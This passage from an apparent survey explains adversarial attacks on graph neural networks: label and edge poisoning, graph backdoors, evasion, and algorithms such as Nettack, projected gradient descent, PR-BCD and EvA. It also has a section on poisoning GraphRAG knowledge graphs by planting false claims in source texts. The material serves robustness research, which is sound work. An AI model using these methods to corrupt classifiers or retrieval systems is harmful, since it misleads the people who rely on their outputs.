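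Flipping a single label can do a lot of damage when there are few labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues show that one flip can reduce a GCN's accuracy by 50% on the Karate Club network, a small social network. They also cite an earlier attack in which one flip lowered a GCN's accuracy by more than 17% on a reduced version of Cora-ML.

An attacker may change labels and edges together. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each kind of change its own budget, so setting one budget to zero limits the attack to the other kind. Separate budgets make sense because a false label affects predictions only through the learned parameters, while a false edge may also affect them through the graph used for prediction.

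Label propagation does not fit this distinction neatly. This older method spreads known labels along the edges and has no learned weights, so a false label directly affects the predictions for nearby nodes. Fitting and predicting are the same computation, so it makes little sense to ask whether the parameters were fitted before or after the attack.

### Node embeddings relearned from the graph

Bojchevski and Günnemann attack node embeddings, the lists of K numbers that summarise each node's position in the graph. Their main target, DeepWalk, learns these embeddings from random walks and uses no node features. A separate classifier then predicts a node's class from its embedding.

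The embeddings are learned parameters, one set per node. The classifier does not take the graph as input, so a new edge has no effect on any prediction unless someone relearns the embeddings. An attack on the embeddings is therefore always poisoning. Like label poisoning, it takes effect only after retraining, even though the attacker changes edges.

The distinction is harder to draw when a classifier takes node embeddings as input. To attack a single node, Bojchevski and Günnemann train a classifier on the clean embeddings and keep it fixed. For each candidate edge flip, they estimate the node's new embedding and use the classifier to measure the margin by which the true class still leads. They then choose the flips that leave the smallest margins. The attack is poisoning for the embedding model but evasion for the classifier, because the classifier's input changes while its weights do not.

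Keeping the classifier fixed simplifies the problem. A complete formulation would have three levels: the attacker chooses edges, the learner computes embeddings from them, and the learner then fits a classifier to the embeddings. Bojchevski and Günnemann leave this to future work and instead average over ten randomly trained classifiers. With a budget of the target's degree plus three, and with embeddings relearned after the attack, the simplified method still caused an average of 77.89% of targets on Cora to be misclassified, compared with 33.64% for random flips.

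### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker attaches a trigger, such as a small subgraph, to some training nodes before training, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with a class the attacker has chosen. After training, the attacker attaches the trigger to any node they want the model to assign to that class.

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) defends against a version in which the attacker also gives the chosen training nodes false labels, and attaches triggers to nodes in an unseen test graph by the same procedure as in training. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) studies a more restricted attacker who cannot change labels and must make the model rely on the trigger even though every training label is correct.

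Backdoors count as poisoning because the learner trains on the altered graph, but as in evasion, the attacker also alters the input of the finished model. Unlike in pure poisoning or pure evasion, neither change should work without the other. The backdoored model should classify nodes correctly when there is no trigger, or its owner would notice, and a model trained on clean data is not particularly likely to associate the trigger with the attacker's class. By contrast, the edge a–u in the example is enough on its own to make the retrained model misclassify t. Gosch and colleagues, in their 2024 work on certificates, accordingly assume that a poisoning attacker wants errors on the test nodes, while a backdoor attacker wants errors only on test nodes under their control.

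*Poisoning × Evasion* (Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann, 2023) describes an attacker who changes the graph before training and again afterwards, without using a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues later stated that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, which seems too strong.

### Scheduled retraining on live data

Suppose a payment company scores accounts every day and retrains its fraud detector once a month. A fraudster who makes a payment today adds an edge to the graph that the current model uses, which is evasion. At the end of the month, the same edge becomes part of the training data, and the attack becomes poisoning. The attack is hard to classify by stage because deployment data keep becoming training data, but for each version of the model it is clear whether the edge affected the parameters.

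In the five-node graph, the edge b–t would work until the day of retraining, a–u would work only from that day on, and t–u would work throughout. A fraudster who needs one transaction to go through this week could use b–t, but one who wants to keep using an account needs something like t–u.

An attacker with continuing access can also plan for both phases. Erdogan and colleagues call this a symbiotic attack, and consider it realistic for public graphs and for graphs extracted from social media. If G₁ is the graph at training time and G₂ the graph at test time, the attacker solves

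max_{G₁ ∈ Φ(G)} L_atk(θ*; G₂)  subject to  θ* ∈ argmin_θ L_train(θ; G₁)  and  G₂ ∈ argmax_{G″ ∈ Φ(G₁)} L_atk(θ*; G″).

The condition on θ* is the inner problem of poisoning, and the condition on G₂ is an evasion attack on the resulting model. The simpler of the two methods spends half the budget on poisoning and the other half on evasion after training. The other method runs a trial evasion attack inside every step of the poisoning attack, to steer training towards models that will be easy to evade.

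Combining poisoning and evasion can be much more effective than using either alone. With a budget of 5% of the edges, the combined attack reduced a GCN's accuracy on the PubMed citation network from 78% to 3%, compared with 12% under poisoning alone and 41% under evasion alone. But against a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, evasion alone did more damage on the two smaller graphs than splitting the budget between the two attacks.

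### Attacks on graph-based retrieval

"Poisoning" has a looser meaning in work on language models that retrieve information. In graph-based retrieval, or GraphRAG, a language model reads a collection of texts and extracts entities and the relations between them, which become the nodes and edges of a knowledge graph. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the relevant part of this graph and a language model writes an answer from it. In *KEPo*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) define poisoning as adding malicious data to the source texts so that false knowledge enters the graph. They also note that retrieval improves a language model without training it.

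By the parameter criterion, these attacks are evasion, because the attacker changes what the language model reads before it answers and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts its attack with conventional graph poisoning on other grounds: the attacker cannot see the graph and can change it only by writing text. In one example, the attacker plants the claim that the malware Stuxnet uses process hollowing, when the true relation in the graph is that it uses DLL injection. This false edge corrupts the answers to "How to mitigate the malware Stuxnet?" and to the corresponding question about detecting it.

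The name is still understandable because, as in poisoning, the attacker acts before a question is asked, the false data persist, and one change can spoil many answers. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) reports that changing less than 0.05% of the text reduced answer accuracy from 95% to 50%.

The attacker must also anticipate a computation that happens after the attack, here the construction of the graph rather than training. Liang and colleagues tested an older attack that adds wrong answers to the text collection. On questions about cybersecurity, it succeeded 97.4% of the time against ordinary text retrieval and 68.4% against GraphRAG. They explain that the language model may drop a false claim while extracting relations, and that retrieval favours well-connected entities, while a newly invented entity has few connections. Chen and colleagues get around this by inventing a history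 in which the true fact held until the false one replaced it, so that the false claim connects to the existing graph.

The knowledge graph is computed from the data, much like an embedding, and GraphRAG also runs a clustering algorithm to group its entities. One could count this as training, in which case the attack is poisoning for the index and evasion for the language model, the same division as between DeepWalk and its classifier. The distinction matters more when someone trains a model on the knowledge graph. *RAG Safety* (2025) notes that most earlier attacks on knowledge graphs targeted embedding models, which learn a list of numbers for each entity and use it to predict missing relations. A false relation poisons such a model in the strict sense, and deleting the relation does not repair the embeddings until someone retrains them. In a retrieval system, deleting the false text and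 rebuilding the graph is enough, because the language model never learned from that text.

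## When the test nodes are already in the training graph

The usual benchmarks, Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, are single graphs designed for transductive learning. An evasion attacker is meant to alter only the test data, but in the transductive setting the test and training data overlap. Zügner and colleagues concluded in 2018 that an attack on a fixed model is unrealistic in this setting, and Gosch and colleagues concluded in 2023 that defending against such an attack is trivial.

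### The argument for always retraining

Zügner and colleagues reason as follows:

1. Node classification usually happens in the transductive setting, where the test nodes' features and edges are training data.
2. Anyone who alters the test nodes therefore alters the training data.
3. The model's parameters must therefore come from the altered graph, so an attack that treats them as fixed is not realistic.

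This is why the parameters in their Problem 1 come from retraining.

Step 2 is correct, although the effect on training can be zero, as it is for the edge t–u in the previous section's five-node graph.

Step 3 also requires the attack to come before training. In a purely transductive task, the learner wants classes for a fixed list of nodes, and can compute and save them all as soon as training ends. A false edge added after they are saved can't change them. For a one-off task, such as sorting an archive of papers by topic, the objection therefore seems right, because the attacker can affect the predictions only by poisoning the training data.

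*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* argues that anyone who studies evasion has to train inductively, because transductive learning requires the training and test graphs to be identical and an evasion attacker makes them differ. Gosch and colleagues agree that evasion on a transductive benchmark is, strictly speaking, an inductive problem. It is an unusual one, however, because the attacker's changes are the only difference between the two graphs.

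### A model that stores the clean graph

A learner who has seen the clean graph can undo all of an attacker's changes if there are no other changes to the graph. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (*Graph Robustness Benchmark*, 2021) noticed this in a KDD Cup 2020 competition where attackers injected nodes into a large academic graph. The test nodes were available during training, so a defender could memorise the genuine nodes and recognise the injected ones.

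Gosch and colleagues turned the idea into two propositions. Let err(f) be the number of test nodes that a model f misclassifies on the clean graph G, and let err_adv(f) be the largest number it misclassifies on any graph in Φ(G). Now add a memory to f. The new model f̃ stores G during training, and at test time it replaces whatever graph it receives with G before running f:

f̃(G′) = f(G) for every G′ ∈ Φ(G)

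Proposition 1 states that, for any GNN f,

err_adv(f̃) = err(f̃) = err(f).

With a stored copy of the clean graph, the model makes the same mistakes as before on that graph, and no attack can cause more. In the five-node graph, adding the edge b–t after training lowered the target's score from +3.53 to −0.59. With the stored copy, the score stays at +3.53 whichever edge the attacker adds.

Proposition 2 concerns adversarial training, in which the learner looks for the parameters with the fewest errors under the worst attack. Let θ* be the parameters with the fewest errors on the clean graph, and suppose the attacker is free to change nothing, so that G is in Φ(G). Then

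err_adv(f̃_θ*) = min_θ err(f_θ) ≤ min_θ err_adv(f_θ).

The equality is Proposition 1 applied to θ*. The inequality holds because an attacker who changes nothing gets err(f_θ) errors, so the worst attack on any θ causes at least that many. Ordinary training plus a stored graph therefore does at least as well as the best possible adversarial training of f. This result is idealised because finding θ* would require the true labels of the test nodes. Proposition 1 does not require those labels, and it alone shows that a model can get a perfect robustness score without having learned anything about resisting attacks.

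Storing the graph does not help against poisoning, because the learner receives only the altered graph and would store that. If the attacker adds the edge a–u before training, the target's score is −0.46 whether or not the learner stores the graph.

Neither proposition holds in the inductive setting. There the graph grows from G to some larger graph G⁺ after training, and the attacker alters G⁺. The learner wants a low value of

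err_adv(f) = 𝔼[ max_{G′ ∈ Φ(G⁺)} (errors of f on the new nodes of G′) ],

where 𝔼 is the average over the ways the graph might grow. Replacing G′ with the stored G would delete the very nodes the model has to classify, and the learner has no clean copy of their edges. Memory still covers part of the graph, though. As *EvA* points out, a defender can easily revert a flip between two nodes that were both present in training.

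### Pseudo-labels and near-perfect scores on Cora

A learner can also retain the clean graph less openly, through self-training. In self-training, a first model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts a class for every unlabelled node. These predictions are called pseudo-labels. A second model, starting from scratch, then learns from the true labels and the pseudo-labels together. Combined with adversarial training, this gives

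min_θ max_{G′ ∈ Φ(G)} [ Σ_{v ∈ V_L} ℓ(f_θ(G′)_v, c_v) + Σ_{v ∈ V_U} ℓ(f_θ(G′)_v, ĉ_v) ],

where ℓ is the loss for one node and ĉ_v is the pseudo-label of node v. In the transductive setting V_U contains the test nodes, and the first model computed ĉ_v on the clean graph. The second model thus practises giving, on attacked graphs, the answers that the first model gave for the same nodes before any attack.

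Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of adversarial training and self-training by training a GCN on Cora with neither, with each alone, and with both. The attacker in adversarial training could change 10% of the edges. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training alone could even reduce robustness, and adding it to self-training helped only slightly. The pattern was the same for other models, for a 5% budget and on Citeseer. Gosch and colleagues conclude that the gains Xu and colleagues had credited to adversarial training in 2019 came mostly from pseudo-labels, which leaked information about the clean test nodes.

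The four-way comparison does not prove that leakage explains the gain, because self-training also helps when nothing can leak. In the inductive experiments on Cora, the pseudo-labels cover only nodes in the training graph, which excludes the test nodes. Under a strong attack, a normally trained GCN misclassified 55.9% of the test nodes, a self-trained one 51.3%, and one with both self-training and adversarial training 50.9%. Self-training again accounts for nearly all of the gain, this time without leakage.

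Their experiment with a more flexible model, GPRGNN, is better evidence of memorisation. GPRGNN first applies an ordinary neural network to each node's features, which gives a matrix H of class scores, and then mixes these scores over the graph:

Z = softmax( γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ₁₀Â¹⁰H )

The learned number γₖ sets how much the model uses information from k steps of mixing. If every γₖ except γ₀ is zero, the model ignores the edges. A GCN cannot do this because its mixing is fixed.

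Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN on Cora with pseudo-labels, against an attacker who could make as many changes as the graph has edges. It misclassified 18.0% of the test nodes on the clean graph, and the most damaging of four attacks with the same budget raised the rate to only 19.4%. A GCN trained the same way deteriorated rapidly under attack. Their explanation is that GPRGNN memorised which features went with which pseudo-label. Those pairs remain valid under attack because the attacker changes only edges.

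The next table compares this model with the inductive results. It shows misclassification rates (%) on Cora under PR-BCD, a gradient-based attack.

| Budget | GPRGNN, adversarial training, transductive | GPRGNN, adversarial training, inductive | GCN, normal training, inductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.0 | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| 10% | 18.3 | 28.1 | 40.9 |
| 25% | 18.4 | 33.7 | 55.9 |

Besides the setting, the GPRGNN columns differ in the attacker's budget during training, which was 100% for the transductive model and 20% for the inductive one, and in the size of the test set, which is smaller in the inductive setting. Even so, the transductive model's near-immunity disappears when the test nodes are new. Some protection remains. With a 25% attack budget in the inductive setting, GPRGNN misclassified 48.0% of the test nodes after normal training, 39.2% after self-training, and 33.7% after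 self-training combined with adversarial training. Adding adversarial training therefore reduced the error by about 5.5 percentage points.

Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier works on adversarial training for GNNs, all of which used the transductive setting. The robustness reported in those works may be partly memorisation, though we cannot tell how much from the list alone.

### Objections to poisoning

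Retraining on the altered graph avoids the memory problem, but some researchers consider poisoning the less realistic attack. Zheng and colleagues argue that a learner who has the original graph can train on that instead. Without the original, the learner has nothing to compare the altered graph with, so it makes little sense to require the attacker's changes to be unnoticeable, for example by preserving the degree distribution.

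The first half of the dilemma repeats the argument about the stored graph that clean data, if available, defeat the attack. The second half is a good objection to the degree test but a weaker objection to poisoning itself, because a budget can also describe what an attacker can afford. A fraudster who has to pay for every false transaction faces a limit whether or not anyone can notice the result.

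*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* adds that the training process does not reveal poisoned data, since a GCN trained on Cora with entirely random labels still reached nearly 100% training accuracy. The same paper argues that studying models trained on heavily poisoned graphs is impractical, because real trainers are unlikely to use such data. These two points conflict, because trainers who cannot tell that a graph is poisoned have no reason to reject it.

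### Matching the attack to the setting

Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that evasion is mainly of interest for inductive learning and poisoning for transductive learning. Experiments by Erdogan and colleagues support the claim about poisoning. They attacked a GCN in both settings with a budget of 5% of the edges. The table shows misclassification rates (%).

| | Clean | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
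| Cora, transductive | 22 | 59 | 54 |
| Cora, inductive | 25 | 58 | 32 |
| Citeseer, transductive | 32 | 59 | 60 |
| Citeseer, inductive | 33 | 59 | 38 |

Poisoning loses most of its effect when the test nodes arrive after training, probably because the attacker can no longer attach false edges to them and has to influence predictions almost entirely through the learned parameters.

Evasion does about equal damage in both settings. The transductive GCN has also seen the clean graph, but ordinary training gives it no way to restore that graph at test time. Because memorisation is possible, a successful transductive evasion attack shows that a model is vulnerable, but a failed one may mean either that the model is robust or that it has only memorised the answers. This ambiguity is a serious problem for a paper that proposes a new defence and reports that it survives. It has little effect on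 the main finding of Mujkanovic and colleagues, who tested seven defences under both evasion and poisoning and found them weaker than advertised.

The division fits deployed systems less well. Zheng and colleagues consider attacks on models already trained and in use to be the most common in practice. One example is the payment company that retrains its fraud detector once a month. Between retrainings, the detector uses new payments to score accounts in its training graph, so the conclusion of Zügner and colleagues does not follow. Using a stored copy of the old graph would not solve the problem either, because it would discard the new honest payments along with the false ones.

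Gosch and colleagues similarly say that robustness to evasion is most relevant where the data can change naturally. Their formal definition of the inductive setting allows the graph to gain new nodes, its existing nodes and edges to change, or the test graph to be entirely new. Whether evasion is a sensible threat therefore depends more on whether the graph can change for innocent reasons between training and prediction than on whether the model has seen the test node before.

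### What recent studies do

Many researchers have accepted the memorisation argument, but the field still has no standard setting. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization* (2024) adopts a fully inductive setting because of this argument. So does *EvA* (2025), which trains on part of the graph, validates on a larger part and attacks the complete graph at test time.

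*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) studies models that output a set of classes with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. It follows earlier work in using transductive evasion, but acknowledges that this setup is flawed and that an inductive one would be more realistic.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, from May 2026, uses a transductive setting throughout. For each target node, its procedure trains a model on the clean graph, computes an attack and records whether the fixed model misclassifies the target. It then retrains the model on the same altered graph and records the result again. On Gosch and colleagues' argument, the evasion scores could overstate the robustness of a defence that memorises clean data. But the procedure is useful for studying retraining because both scores come from the same target and the same changes to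 the graph. An inductive version of the poisoning test would have to keep the target out of the training graph, which would change the attack as well as the model.

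## Attacks on a model that stays fixed

When the parameters stay at θ₀, an attacker can evaluate a candidate graph by running the trained model on it once. If a run took a millisecond, trying each flip on its own on Cora-ML would take about 66 minutes, compared with 46 days if each trial needed a one-second training run. Trying every pair of flips would still take about 250 years. The attacker therefore has to find a good solution to the single-level evasion problem by evaluating very few of the graphs in Φ(G).

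Much of the remaining difficulty comes from the edges, which can only be present or absent. Continuous features can be far easier to attack. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives an exact formula for the best feature attack on a GCN when the cost is linear. The attack moves every node's features along the same direction, which depends only on the model's weights, and changes node v's features by an amount proportional to √d̃ᵥ. Multiplying by Â leaves a pattern of this shape unchanged, however many layers the model has, while other patterns fade. Attackers who flip edges have no such formula and rely on approximate searches.

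### Nettack

Nettack, the 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, aims at a single target node t. It replaces the GCN with a simpler surrogate that has no ReLU. The two weight matrices then merge into one matrix W, and the model becomes

Z = softmax( Â² X W ).

The logarithm of softmax subtracts the same number from every class score, so this number cancels when the attacker compares two classes. The attack loss is therefore a difference between two entries of Â²XW:

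L_s = max_{c ≠ c₀} [Â²XW]_{t,c} − [Â²XW]_{t,c₀}

The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and keep W fixed from then on.
2. List every flip that the budget, the attacker nodes and the degree test allow.
3. Give each flip a score, which is the value of L_s after making that flip.
4. Make the flip with the highest score, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

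In a direct attack on Cora-ML, every allowed edge flip touches the target, so there are at most 2,809 of them in each round. Scoring them is fast because the attacker doesn't have to recompute Â². Only row t matters, and for two different nodes u and v its entries have the form

[Â²]ᵤᵥ = ( Aᵤᵥ/d̃ᵤ + Aᵤᵥ/d̃ᵥ + Σₖ Aᵤₖ Aₖᵥ / d̃ₖ ) / √(d̃ᵤ d̃ᵥ),

where the sum runs over the neighbours that u and v have in common. Flipping the edge between m and n changes only Aₘₙ, d̃ₘ and d̃ₙ. The attacker can subtract the few old terms that contain these quantities and add the new ones, which takes the same short time per entry however large the graph is.

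In the three-account example, adding the edge between accounts 2 and 3 raises d̃₂ from 2 to 3. For accounts 1 and 2, the bracket changes from ½ + ½ to ½ + ⅓ and the square root from 2 to √6, so the entry falls from 0.5 to 0.34. Accounts 1 and 3 now share account 2 as a neighbour, so their bracket rises from 0 to ⅓, and dividing by 2 gives an entry of 0.17. Both values match the full calculation.

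The degree test can also be updated quickly, because it depends on the degrees only through a count and a sum of logarithms. Feature changes are simpler still, because the loss is linear in X for a fixed rival class c. Changing feature i of node u from 0 to 1 adds exactly [Â²]ₜᵤ (W_{i,c} − W_{i,c₀}) to the loss. In each round, the attacker compares the best edge flip with the best feature change and makes whichever has the higher score. On average, about three changes were enough to make the surrogate misclassify the target.

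A cheaper alternative estimates all the scores from a single gradient. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes the widely used Fast Gradient Attack, which approximates the effect of a flip as

ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂Aᵤᵥ) · Mᵤᵥ,

where Mᵤᵥ is +1 for adding an edge and −1 for removing one. The attacker makes the flip with the best estimate, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The estimates can be wrong for the reasons given earlier. Zügner and colleagues compared Nettack with a gradient baseline of this type. On PolBlogs, a GCN retrained on the altered graph still classified 41% of the targets correctly after the gradient attack, but only 6% after Nettack. On Cora-ML the difference was only 3% against 1%, so exact scores matter much more on some graphs than on others.

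Nettack's scores are exact only for the surrogate, which omits the real model's ReLU, so they can be wrong for the real model. Choosing flips greedily can also miss the best set, because the attacker never reconsiders the flips in combination.

### Projected gradient descent

Xu and colleagues choose all the flips together instead of one at a time. They give every possible flip i a number sᵢ between 0 and 1. If the edge is missing, sᵢ is the weight of the new edge, and if the edge exists, its weight falls to 1 − sᵢ. The attack loss is now a differentiable function of s, and the attacker can follow its gradient. Each iteration takes a step of size η,

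a = s + η ∇L_atk(s),

and then replaces a with the closest point that respects the budget. This projection is necessary because the step can push entries outside the range from 0 to 1 or make their sum exceed Δ. The closest point has a simple form:

sᵢ = min( 1, max( 0, aᵢ − μ ) )

If clipping the entries to between 0 and 1 brings their sum within the budget Δ, μ is 0. Otherwise, μ is the positive number that makes the sum after clipping exactly Δ. All entries are reduced by the same amount, μ, before clipping, so weak candidates drop to 0 while strong ones can stay at 1.

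Suppose there are five possible flips, the budget is Δ = 2, and the gradient step gives a = (1.5, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, −0.3). Clipping alone gives (1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0), which sums to 2.8 and exceeds the budget. Xu and colleagues find μ by bisection, starting with the interval from min(a) − 1 = −1.3 to max(a) = 1.5. At the lower end every entry clips to 1, and at the upper end every entry clips to 0, so the right value lies between them. Each step tries the midpoint of the current interval, then raises μ if the sum is too high or lowers it if the sum is too low.

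| μ | Entries after clipping | Sum | Interval left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0 | 2.5 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| 0.45 | 1, 0.45, 0.25, 0, 0 | 1.7 | 0.1 to 0.45 |
| 0.275 | 1, 0.625, 0.425, 0, 0 | 2.05 | 0.275 to 0.45 |

After ten trials the interval is less than 0.003 wide. The exact answer is μ = 0.3, which gives s = (1, 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0).

Finally, the attacker has to turn these fractions into whole flips. Xu and colleagues treat each sᵢ as the probability of making flip i and draw 20 random sets of flips. In the example, every set includes flip 1, while flips 2 and 3 appear with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Flips 2 and 3 appear together in 24% of sets, which exceed the budget because they contain three flips. The attacker discards these sets and keeps the most damaging of the rest.

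With 5% of the edges changed and 200 gradient steps, this attack raised the misclassification rate of a fixed GCN from 18.2% to 28.0% on Cora and from 28.9% to 36.0% on Citeseer. A greedy gradient attack on the same fixed model raised the rates to 25.2% and 34.6%. *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* (2026) extends the first of these attacks to change edges and features in the same gradient step.

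### Random blocks for large graphs

Projected gradient descent stores a number and a derivative for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, put this at about 20 GB for PubMed, which has only 19,717 nodes. For Products, a network of 2.4 million items, the full adjacency matrix alone would take 24 TB.

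Their attack, PR-BCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent), uses the fact that nearly all entries of s end up at zero. It keeps only a random block of b pairs in memory:

1. Draw b pairs of nodes at random and set their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on these probabilities and project them onto the budget, as Xu and colleagues do.
3. Keep the pairs whose probability is still positive, and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half are positive, also replace the weakest, so that half the block is always new.
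4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and continue with smaller steps on the ones that remain.
5. Go back to the round with the highest attack loss and sample whole flips from its probabilities.

The extra memory now depends on the block size b rather than on the number of nodes. Most pairs never enter the block. On the arXiv citation network, with 169,000 nodes and about 14 billion pairs, 500 rounds with a block of 500,000 can examine at most 250 million pairs, or less than 2%. The attack can still work without finding the best set of flips because many different sets do serious damage. On small graphs, Geisler and colleagues found that PR-BCD did about as well as the full method over a wide range of block sizes. With 10% of the edges of Cora-ML changed, it raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 17.3% to 35.5%, compared with 33.8% for full projected gradient descent.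 Block size mattered more on larger graphs, though more rounds partly made up for a small block.

Changing roughly 2% of the edges in the Products graph lowered accuracy to below 60%, about the level of a neural network that ignores the edges. Geisler and colleagues attacked single nodes in a graph of 111 million nodes using 11 GB of memory. They estimate that older methods would have needed about an exabyte.

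PR-BCD also works as a targeted attack. In that setting it was slightly stronger than Nettack on Cora-ML, which Geisler and colleagues attribute to Nettack's linear surrogate. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* compared the attacks under a common protocol, in which every attack uses a surrogate and may flip only one edge. Against a fixed GCN on Cora, 32.1% of targets were misclassified under PR-BCD, 29.6% under Nettack and 29.3% under projected gradient descent. On Citeseer the figures were 34.5%, 28.1% and 25.5%. These rates are much lower than in the original Nettack experiments, mainly because those experiments allowed far more flips, up to the target's degree plus two. The benchmark also includes the targets with the highest degrees, which are harder to attack and which Nettack's usual selection tends to leave out.

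### Why cross-entropy wastes the budget

A global attacker who maximises cross-entropy can waste budget without causing new errors. When Geisler and colleagues attacked large graphs, the cross-entropy often rose while the accuracy stayed the same. In an attack on PubMed with a budget of 1% of the edges, they found that much of the budget had gone to nodes the model already misclassified.

The slope of the loss explains why. Let m be the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong class leads the true one, so a node is misclassified when m is positive. With two classes, cross-entropy is ln(1 + eᵐ), and its slope in m is the probability the model gives to the wrong class. The slope is therefore highest for nodes the model already misclassifies by a wide margin. The table compares this slope with those of three alternatives, leaving out constant factors.

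| Attack loss | m = −3 | m = −0.5 | m = 0.5 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Carlini–Wagner, min(m, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh margin, tanh(m) | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The Carlini–Wagner loss, which comes from attacks on image classifiers, gives the attacker no further gain once a node is misclassified. But it gives equal weight to progress on confidently classified nodes and on those near the decision boundary, so in the worst case the attacker weakens many confident nodes without getting any misclassified. Masked cross-entropy counts only the nodes that are still classified correctly, and gives more weight to those near the boundary. Geisler and colleagues prove that a greedy attack using a loss with these two properties finds the best solution, provided that the attacked nodes don't affect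 each other and that nodes with larger margins require more edge flips.

In practice, the best loss also depends on the search method. The next table shows the misclassification rate (%) of a GCN on Cora-ML with 10% of the edges changed. Without an attack, the rate is 17.3%.

| Attack loss | Greedy gradient attack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.4 | 28.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 29.1 | 24.9 |
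| Masked cross-entropy | 35.9 | 26.4 |
| Tanh margin | 34.7 | 33.8 |

Masked cross-entropy is the best choice for the greedy attack but worse than ordinary cross-entropy for projected gradient descent. Geisler and colleagues attribute this to the projection. Once the budget is used up, every iteration subtracts μ from all the entries of s, and only entries with a large enough gradient can offset this. When a node becomes misclassified, masked cross-entropy gives no gradient to the entries for its flips, so they shrink until the model classifies the node correctly again. The node then oscillates around the decision boundary. The tanh margin avoids this because its slope is still high just past the boundary, which pushes the node well beyond it before the gradient fades.

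Cross-entropy sometimes produces a stronger attack than the tanh margin. Geisler and colleagues also took the edge changes they had computed to attack a GCN and applied them to Soft Median, their own defence, which gives less weight to neighbours with unusual features. When projected gradient descent changed 25% of the edges of Cora-ML, cross-entropy led to a misclassification rate of 31.6%, compared with 28.4% for the tanh margin.

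### Evolutionary search

*EvA*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, does not use gradients, partly because they miss the interactions between flips mentioned earlier. For example, the target in the five-node graph has a score of +3.53 under the fixed model. Adding only the edge b–t lowers the score by 4.12, and adding only c–t lowers it by 0.59. An attacker who added up these effects would expect a score of −1.18 from both edges, but the actual score is +0.39. This is because node c, whose feature is 4, lowers the target's average when b is not connected to the target, but raises it once b has pulled the average down to −1.

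To look for such cases in real data, *EvA* sampled pairs of flips at each node of Cora-ML and found several where the two flips together moved the loss in the opposite direction from either flip alone. Each node has nearly four million pairs of flips, so finding several of these cases doesn't show that they are common. The attack results are better evidence that gradient methods miss good solutions.

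*EvA* uses a genetic algorithm. Each candidate solution is a list of Δ node pairs to flip, and the algorithm starts from 1,024 random lists. It repeats these steps 500 times:

1. Apply each list to the graph and count how many attacked nodes the model gets wrong.
2. Keep the best lists. To produce new ones, draw two lists at random, take the better as a parent, find another parent in the same way, and splice the two together.
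3. Replace each pair in the new lists with a random pair, with a probability of 1%. The new pair must include an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly.

The algorithm needs only the model's predictions, so it can maximise the number of errors itself instead of a substitute such as the tanh margin. Storing a list takes memory proportional to the budget, and the attacker can evaluate many lists at once by joining the altered graphs into one large graph with disconnected parts.

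The table shows the misclassification rate (%) of a GCN on Cora-ML in the inductive setting. Without an attack, the rate is 18.9%. The budget is a percentage of the edges that touch the attacked nodes.

| Budget | PR-BCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| 5% | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| 10% | 41.5 | 58.0 |
| 20% | 52.8 | 64.6 |

Across all the experiments, *EvA* lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more than the best earlier attack. Robustness estimates based on PR-BCD alone could therefore be much too optimistic. The advantage remains when each node has its own limit on added edges. With a 5% budget, the misclassification rate was 39.8% under *EvA* and 28.9% under a version of PR-BCD adapted to these limits.

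Most of the gain comes from counting errors directly. With a 5% budget, a basic genetic algorithm that maximised cross-entropy reached a misclassification rate of 21.1%. Improving the random replacements raised this to 27.5%, while switching from cross-entropy to the number of errors raised it to 46.0%. But the choice of loss can't explain the whole lead over PR-BCD, because PR-BCD already uses the tanh margin. *EvA* suggests that gradient methods get stuck in local optima. Consistent with this, larger blocks or more rounds barely helped PR-BCD, whereas a larger population and more rounds kept improving the genetic algorithm.

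The advantage is smaller in other settings. On a network of computer products sold by Amazon, *EvA* led PR-BCD by about four percentage points at a 1% budget and two at 10%. For a single target node, the number of errors can only be 0 or 1, which is too coarse to guide the search, so *EvA* uses the tanh margin instead. In this setting, PR-BCD was better when the attacker could flip only one edge. When the attacker could flip up to ten, PR-BCD failed on 16 of the Cora-ML targets and *EvA* failed on two.

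Large graphs are also difficult because the number of possible lists grows quickly with graph size. On arXiv with a 1% budget, the basic version of *EvA* reached a misclassification rate of 33.1%, slightly below PR-BCD's 33.7%. Splitting the attacked nodes into groups and attacking one group after another raised *EvA*'s rate to 38.9%. Splitting also improved PR-BCD considerably, but *EvA* still had the higher rate.

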